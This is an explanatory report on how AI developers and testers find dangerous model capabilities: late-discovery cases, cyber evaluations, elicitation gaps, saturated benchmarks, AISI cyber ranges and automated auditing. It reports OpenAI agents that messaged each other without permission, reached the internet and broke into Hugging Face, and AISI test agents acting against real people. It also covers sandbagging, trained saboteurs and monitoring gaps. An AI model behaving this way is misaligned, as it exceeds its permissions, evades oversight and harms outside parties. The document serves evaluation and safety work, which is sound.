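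For a dangerous capability, who discovers it first would matter more than how long the discovery is delayed. The first people to get step-by-step arithmetic out of GPT-3 were customers, some of them playing a game. Customers found other abilities too. *GPT-3*, another online reference page, describes one who discovered that the model could write the code for a web page's buttons from a plain description. In the discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a forum post about getting more out of the model through prompting, one user recalled almost quitting several times before finding prompts that worked. A tester with a deadline might have stopped earlier, but a large group of curious users is likely to include someone who keeps trying.

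### Claude Mythos Preview and the source of its hacking skill

Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, as a general-purpose successor to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities. Before letting employees use the model widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Employees began using an early version on February 24. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic announced this on April 7 and limited access to a group of partners working on defence.

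Anthropic's testers therefore recognised the capability within six weeks of the model's first wide internal use and before any public release, which was quick compared with the other cases. However, the leap was large. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of the company's documents, reports that the previous model turned a flaw in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, while the new one did so 72% of the time.

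Anthropic described the skill as a by-product of general improvement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, the case is a real-world example of the general gains described earlier.

Some observers without inside information suspect that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, and their argument is reasonable. Modern training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method very well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of public software to practise on. Anthropic already had the systems for training coding agents, and its safety tests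 had given it experience in setting up hacking tasks. The observers also point out that the gains were largest in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other fields, and a sharp rise in one skill usually means that someone trained for it.

The size of the jump is disputed, and it bears on where the skill came from. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding flaws in software from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

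Some sceptics had seen no real difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that a few of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The April version was much stronger, so tests of the early version badly underestimated the finished model.

The model seems to have improved at more than hacking. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum article, looks at its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The article estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, which would put the model at least four months ahead of its general trend. That is within the range Epoch AI gives for exploits, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different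 baselines. This counts somewhat in favour of Anthropic's account, since a jump confined to hacking would have favoured the direct-training explanation. It doesn't rule out some direct training, since a company could also give a generally improved model practice at hacking.

The two explanations also overlap. Programmers spend much of their time finding and fixing mistakes in code, and many security flaws are such mistakes. A model that has practised programming a lot has therefore practised part of what a hacker does, even if nobody labelled the tasks as security. On the public evidence, it seems plausible that the capability was a by-product, but only Anthropic's training records could show whether it was.

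If the skill was a by-product of other training, the case is further evidence that developers should test for dangerous skills they have not trained. If Anthropic trained the skill directly, it may have been surprised by how much the skill improved, but hardly by the fact that it improved, so the case isn't a good example of late recognition. Other developers could then reproduce the skill by building similar training tasks.

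The other skill, finding flaws, may have improved less than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to its partners, so people were also searching much harder than before. The startup AISLE says that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

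If earlier models could already have found many of these flaws, people were late to recognise that skill, and the main change in April would have been how much money they spent looking for them. Finding flaws would then be a case of poor elicitation, like step-by-step arithmetic, even if the skill at writing exploits was new.

### OpenAI's agents that pooled their work

In May and June 2026, OpenAI started training several models that it did not intend to release, for use in internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one of them later drove an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion happened during cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI was running to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need.

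The agents proved able to cooperate without permission. OpenAI had given them separate tasks and, in many training and test set-ups, no means of communicating. They nevertheless left messages for one another, shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI concluded that this let them achieve far more than any one agent could have. They mostly cooperated on problems on which agents were stuck. During the intrusion, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

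The agents showed a propensity to contact each other unasked. Pooling their work also gave them capabilities that testers would have underestimated if they had looked only at the results of separate agents. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were allowed to cooperate, so it too may have been a side effect of training for something useful.

The first known message dates from May 12, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and that some agents had reached the internet when they should not have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Employees on call traced the activity to the agents' messages and decided the test could continue.

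On July 4, heavy activity by the agents caused an internal service to fail, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message exchange or did not see its significance. Their repairs incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new way to communicate. Another alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI's investigators linked the alert to the intrusion on July 20, ten weeks after the first message and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation.

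People saw the signs and did not understand them, but no single person misread all the evidence. One team saw the behaviour in May, other employees judged the June alert, and the leaders in July did not know everything their colleagues had learned. A request for a missing file looks trivial by itself, but anyone who had connected it with the later signs would have had a better chance of recognising a new kind of behaviour.

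A gap in testing also contributed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This result probably makes the signs seem easier to spot than they were, because the company already knew what it was looking for. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios notes.

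There is less evidence about May and June than about July. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the earlier dates. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This omission matters because it leaves unclear why the people on call in June let the test continue. They may have thought the messages harmless, in which case better training in what to look for would help. Or they may have recognised a problem but judged it too small to justify stopping, which would call for different rules about when to stop.

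### Selection and missing comparisons

The delays in these four cases are probably shorter than is typical, because a list of known cases leaves out capabilities that nobody has found yet. Suppose that developers missed 100 capabilities in models released in 2024, and that half are found after one year and the other half after ten. A list drawn up in 2026 would include only the first half, so the average delay would appear to be one year, when the true average would be five and a half years.

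The cases also do not show how often recognition comes late. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many dangerous capabilities developers recognised in time, and those successes attract little attention. A test that works as planned may get only a few lines in a long technical document.

The list also depends on which cases become public. Ekins and Urbina chose to publish, and a victim outside OpenAI had already reported that company's incident. A similar failure that stayed inside one company might never become public. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Such incidents may have become more common, or companies may have started looking harder or become more willing to talk about them.

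The link to automated AI research is weaker still. MegaSyn automated part of drug research rather than AI research, and people discovered step-by-step prompting by hand. The two recent cases come from companies where AI already did much of the research, but OpenAI's agents were taking security tests when they broke into Hugging Face. Claude Mythos Preview may be the closest to a case where automated research contributed to an unexpected capability, because its progress was faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to other factors, though it was less confident in its conclusions about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

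## How dangerous capability evaluations work and what they miss

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Developers use these evaluations to avoid late discoveries like the ones above. Testers first describe how the harm could happen and choose tasks that stand in for it. They then try to bring out the model's best performance, score the results and compare the scores with a threshold. They conclude that the model has the capability, that it does not, or that they cannot tell.

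OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because the company published its conclusions at two stages and outside groups tested the same model.

### One cyber evaluation, step by step

A threat model is a tester's description of a possible harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that it should cover who the attackers might be, what they would do with the AI model and which capabilities matter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) considers two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could use it to attack computer systems, or the model could attack them without anyone's permission. Both require the same hacking skills, so the same capability tests are relevant to both.

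The company also had a capability threshold. Its safety framework, a published policy that matches safeguards to capabilities, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

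Testing this on a real power grid would be irresponsible, so testers need substitute tasks. One of OpenAI's was ExploitBench, which Epoch AI describes as 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model is given a description of each flaw and has to write an exploit for it. This tests only half of the first condition, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw. So OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it had to find flaws itself.

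To elicit the model's capabilities, OpenAI reported benchmark results with the access it planned to give vetted defenders, not the settings for ordinary users. Under those ordinary settings, a low score might have meant only that the model had refused to help.

Scoring an exploit is fairly simple, since a program can check whether the attack worked, but graders still make mistakes. Anthropic found that its grader for Cybench, another hacking benchmark, had marked some successful answers as wrong, so some earlier scores were too low.

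A score can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test material during training. The company built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, and Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. We can't tell from the drop how much of the perfect score came from memory, because the newer flaws may have been harder. During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had given it.

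OpenAI compared the evidence with its threshold twice. On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. By then the model had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described only these two attacks in any detail, so the conclusion also involved judgment.

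### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

A few genuine successes are enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, testers have to argue that it would fail in any set-up a determined attacker might try. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument and point out that an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, also evaluated Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

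This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Even if they had used the same target, Irregular's failures would not disprove OpenAI's successes, because a failure shows only that one attempt in one set-up did not work.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence, and it is possible to calculate how strong. Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

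(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 3% after 100 attempts without a success. Someone who ran such a model 1,000 times could therefore expect as many as 30 successes. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts might still succeed ten times.

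Tests of long attacks often involve only about ten attempts, because each one is expensive. If a model fails all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%, so it might succeed about one time in four.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. Attempts that share a prompt and a scaffold may all fail for the same reason, such as a badly configured tool, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one. The bound applies only to the testers' tasks and set-up. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which nine leading models failed to exploit a real, unseen flaw in a large software library. That result concerns a single flaw, and Astra has since found several zero-days in other software.

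Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose, which makes a low score weaker evidence still.

Testers can also wrongly conclude that a model has a dangerous capability. In the Booz Allen tests, nearly every model did well against a flaw that the testers had planted, so success on planted flaws would have poorly predicted success on the real one. A model may also remember the answer or benefit from a mistake in the test environment. But testers can investigate a success by reading the log and repeating the attack on a clean system. Failures are much harder to investigate because the log doesn't contain the attempt that would have worked.

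### How testers measure the elicitation gap

To measure the elicitation gap, testers improve the set-up, usually by giving the model better tools, more training or more computing power, and see how much the score rises.

Better tools can raise a model's score substantially, as with the scaffold that roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on programming problems. The choice of tasks can matter too. Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and found that almost every successful attack by Claude Mythos Preview used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet 4.6 had spent its effort on the two most promising flaws without being able to exploit them, and explored the others once those were gone. A tester who had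 seen only the original results would have underestimated Sonnet 4.6.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Testers can fine-tune a model on problems like those in the test and then measure the improvement. This matters most when attackers could do the same, for instance if a company has published the model or someone has stolen it. An improvement doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, since the extra training may have taught it.

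Some training mainly affects whether a model is willing to help. Anthropic runs some of its evaluations on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. In one of the Booz Allen tests, a model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity accepted the same task and completed it. The first model's refusal did not show that it lacked the skill.

The best recent measurements concern how much computing power a model can use during a test. In June 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their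 number roughly indicates how much work it can do. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit new answers repeatedly.

The gains outside cybersecurity, averaged over six models, varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
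| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in programming are not very surprising, because testers already allow large budgets there. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

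For the hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving with more computing power at the limit of 50 million tokens, by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The test therefore did not measure the most that any of these models could do.

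Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit new answers added 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they did not. The study did not make this comparison for hacking, but hackers usually find out whether an attack has worked, so a test that withholds this information may underestimate what hackers could achieve.

McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods, so the true gaps are probably larger than they measured. They found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget. If this continues, tests with a fixed budget will underestimate each generation by more than the last, so a gap measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

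### Setting a safety margin

Testers can allow for the elicitation gap by adding a safety margin. Shah and colleagues describe how a developer translates a capability threshold into a score on a set of tasks. With a margin, the developer acts at some lower score. A simple version is

*A* = *D* − *G* − *P*,

where *A* is the score that triggers action, *D* is the score at which the model would be dangerous, *G* is the estimated elicitation gap and *P* is the progress that the developer expects before the next evaluation. For example, suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of the tasks. If better elicitation could add 15 points and further training another 10, the developer should act at 35%.

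Estimating *G* is the hard part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 40 points from a better scaffold, and GPT-3 gained 36 points on arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps. The margin of about 12 points that the table above might suggest would have been much too small for either model.

Developers can also give testers advantages over a real attacker. Shah and colleagues recommend this for red teams, the people who try to break a model's safeguards. A developer might give a red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or weaken the safeguards to make an attack easier. The same idea works for capability tests. If the developer thinks attackers will spend $10,000 per target, its testers could spend $100,000. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the gap in points, though it covers only the kinds of elicitation testers think of.

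A developer that always uses a large margin will restrict many harmless models. A large margin can also make a test unable to rule out danger. If a model is dangerous at a score of 20% and the margin is 25 points, the trigger is below zero, so even a model that fails every task could be dangerous. The testers then need easier tasks, because a model that fails those is less likely to manage the dangerous ones, but new models master easy tasks first.

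### When models reach the top of a test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, ten times each, and the model succeeded in all 350 attempts. The company says the benchmark is no longer informative enough about the most capable models.

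A benchmark can saturate below 100% because some of its tasks are faulty. CyberGym asks models to reproduce known software flaws from a description, and Epoch AI found that about 5% of its descriptions are not specific enough. A model that scores 95% may therefore already be at the ceiling.

AISI has the same problem with a set of shorter hacking tasks that it uses to track progress. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The limit makes models comparable,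 but the resulting score doesn't measure a model's full ability.

Replacing a saturated test can be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, one in which models would exploit unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Its chief executive told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

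A saturated test still has some uses. Unless contamination inflated the result, a full score is good evidence that the model has at least the skill the test measures. Testers can also keep running the test on smaller or cheaper models to see when the skill becomes widely available. If a strong model fails a test that its predecessors passed, then probably either the set-up is faulty or the model is not using its full ability. Testers can also track the cost of each success, which can keep falling after the score stops rising. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than its predecessor's, assuming both models cost the same per token.

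### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI has responded to saturation mainly by building harder tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the limited complexity and lack of realism of capture-the-flag challenges among the reasons for moving beyond them. AISI now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out an entire attack, moving from machine to machine.

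The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a site with operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

| Range | Model | Attempts in which the model completed the attack |
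|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

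The earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack evaluation. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The average is useful because it shows progress before a model can complete the whole attack.

With only ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Even if the two versions were equally good, the later one would come out at least that far ahead more than one time in ten. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower and did better on several other benchmarks, so the improvement is very likely real.

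The Cooling Tower range shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview treated the model's failure on the range as a limit on how much it had improved, but a later version of the same model completed it. The original failure was also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers and the test therefore gave little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

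On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found ways in that the designers had not intentionally created. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range already seems close to saturation for these two models.

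These results could overstate the danger. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, partly because its ranges did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The elicitation gap makes models look weaker than they are, while the absence of defenders makes them look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

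### Testing before release or during training

Many evaluations happen shortly before a model's release, when the developer has usually trained it for months and employees may already be using it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published its test results. Testing just before release can protect the public, but it comes too late to prevent harm during training or earlier internal use.

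Outside testers also have little time, and some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says this is largely because companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. Short windows also affect which tests get built. Ghanem says AISI chose automated tests early on partly because it needed to learn as much as possible in a short time.

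Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a model with bad goals could already cause damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, supports this argument.

Earlier testing would also shorten the time during which a capability goes unnoticed. Suppose training takes four months, six weeks of internal use follow, and a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any point in training. If the only test comes at the end of internal use, the capability goes unnoticed for about three and a half months on average. With monthly tests during training, the average falls to about two weeks.

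However, monthly tests would multiply the computing power and staff needed, and both are already scarce. Results from an unfinished model also go out of date quickly, as Mythos Preview's did. A developer might reasonably run a short set of tests every month and a full evaluation only when the scores jump, although this would miss a capability that the short tests don't cover. More outside testing would also give more people access to unreleased models, which increases the risk of theft.

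The tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and started to monitor the tests as they run. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluations. The tighter controls make the tests safer but may widen the elicitation gap, because attackers won't have the same restrictions.

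Developers have moved some checks earlier. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees use it, and Anthropic carried out a similar review of Mythos Preview. These reviews mainly assess how a model tends to behave, so a well-behaved model could pass them before anyone knows what it can do.

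## Searching for capabilities that no test covers

A test built from a threat model can find only the kind of capability its designers had in mind. To find one that nobody has anticipated, testers have to search by giving a model many varied tasks and seeing what it can do. People do this informally whenever a new model comes out. Since 2025, researchers have had AI models do much of the searching.

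### One model proposes tasks for another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a program in which one language model, the "scientist", looks for the abilities of another, the "subject". In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played both roles for 5,000 rounds.

The program keeps an archive of tasks, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round the scientist reads a sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task. It writes the task as code, with two versions of the problem, instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answer. If a problem has one right answer, the code checks it directly, but GPT-4o judges answers such as short stories. The scientist also sees how the subject does and can revise the task up to five times to correct mistakes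 or make it harder.

The program then finds the five most similar tasks in the archive and discards the new one unless GPT-4o judges it "interestingly new". The subject attempts each task five times, and the program records a capability only if at least three attempts succeed. At the end, the program groups similar tasks together.

GPT-4o kept 1,330 tasks, which fell into 25 clusters ranging from logic puzzles to drafting contracts. The experiment cost about $450, or 34 cents per task kept. It revealed strengths and weaknesses that would be hard to guess from each other. The model solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle that the researchers could not find online. But when told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

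Lu and colleagues checked the results with a large survey, whose participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the subject's answers agreed fairly well with the automated scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that both accepted exactly the same answers. The automated judge accepted slightly too many answers, and agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. As tasks got harder, the success rate fell steeply when people judged the answers but hardly changed when the automated judge did. This is a serious weakness in a search for dangerous capabilities, which are likely to involve difficult tasks.

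Even the successes that the researchers selected by hand need checking. In one, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from flat views of it. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, and the answer counted as a success.

The researchers also had trouble picking out the surprising results. They asked members of the public, who marked about 37% of tasks as surprising. In an archive of this size, that would leave almost 500 tasks for an expert to read. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising were unreliable too, so the researchers chose the examples themselves. A developer could therefore have a dangerous capability in its archive without noticing it.

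### Choosing the next test by uncertainty

Searching for novelty can waste tests on tasks whose results are easy to predict. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) instead choose to test next the capability on which a model's score is least certain. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 problems. They place similar capabilities close together on a map and assume that a model's scores change smoothly across it. After a few tests, a statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the remaining scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

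Suppose a tester has measured one capability exactly, and its score has a correlation of *ρ* with the score on another. The first score leaves a share of 1 − *ρ*² of the second score's variance unexplained. The tester would therefore learn little from testing the second capability if the correlation is 0.9, which leaves only 19% unexplained, but much more if it is 0.2, which leaves 96%.

However, this formula does not contain the first score, so a surprisingly high result does little to direct further tests to that part of the map. Afkanpour and colleagues mention another rule, testing wherever the model might plausibly score very high, which suits a search for danger better.

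The smoothness assumption is also questionable, because a capability that emerges suddenly would appear on the map as a sharp change. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical study of benchmarks, argues that testers can locate such changes efficiently only if they use earlier results to concentrate later tests around them. In any case, the 78 capabilities were fixed in advance, so the method could reveal an unexpected strength at something on the list, but not a skill that o4-mini had left off it.

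Testers can also adapt the difficulty of the tasks. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for tasks that a model passes about half the time. They use a standard model of test results in which

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. A result is most informative when the two are equal, which makes the chance of passing 50%. Their program makes requests harder by adding complications, and it rewards itself by 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the observed pass rate. It creates new tasks only when a model falls outside the range covered by nine reference models, so a strong model doesn't simply reach the top of the test.

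This is a good way to measure a known skill but a poor way to find a rare, dangerous one. If a model can break into a system twice in a hundred attempts, that may be enough for an attacker, yet the program would give that task a reward of only 0.04 out of 1. Testers worried about severe harm should probably look for any success on very hard tasks, as well as the point where the model succeeds half the time.

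### Audits by AI agents

An agent can search more flexibly than a program that poses separate questions, because it can follow up on what it sees. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model holds long conversations with the model under test, simulating its users and tools, and a judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri is mostly used to test for propensities such as deception rather than capabilities, but its record is useful evidence on whether an agent can find something that nobody has described to it.

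In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings of texts for the investigated model to continue. Much of that gain disappeared on the models hardest to audit.

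Giving the agent transcripts from Petri lowered its success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Petri starts each audit from a written instruction called a seed, and Sheshadri and colleagues think its standard seeds covered too narrow a range of situations. The set has since grown to more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, but people still have to come up with them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the behavior an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

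Agents may also find evidence that is then lost when their results are combined. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind trial at Anthropic with five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher working with these results correctly identified all five models within two hours, but the automated reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The summaries of single transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the system dropped this evidence when it combined them.

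An average can hide rare behaviour. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. Someone looking for a rare capability should therefore read the most extreme results rather than rely on an average.

Some audits that suit propensities don't suit capabilities. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the auditor continues a realistic working session and has instructions not to push the model in any direction. That is sensible for learning what a model does by itself, but an auditor trying to learn what the model can do should push it hard.

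### Studying how people use a model

Users try things that tests run by people or models don't cover, as GPT-3's customers did when they discovered step-by-step prompting. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that looks for patterns in large numbers of conversations. It removes private details, summarises the conversations and groups them by topic, without a predefined list of topics. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system helped detect coordinated misuse that could not be seen in any single conversation, and that Anthropic also used it to watch for unknown problems at times of increased uncertainty. Clio remains in use, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*.

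A cluster of conversations shows what people wanted from a model, but not necessarily what the model managed to do, so a sudden cluster about drug synthesis might consist mostly of failures. The published results also excluded business customers, including everyone who reaches the models through their own software, where many long agent tasks probably take place. Public use begins only after release, so this method can shorten the delay in recognizing a new capability but can't prevent it.

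### Estimating what remains unseen

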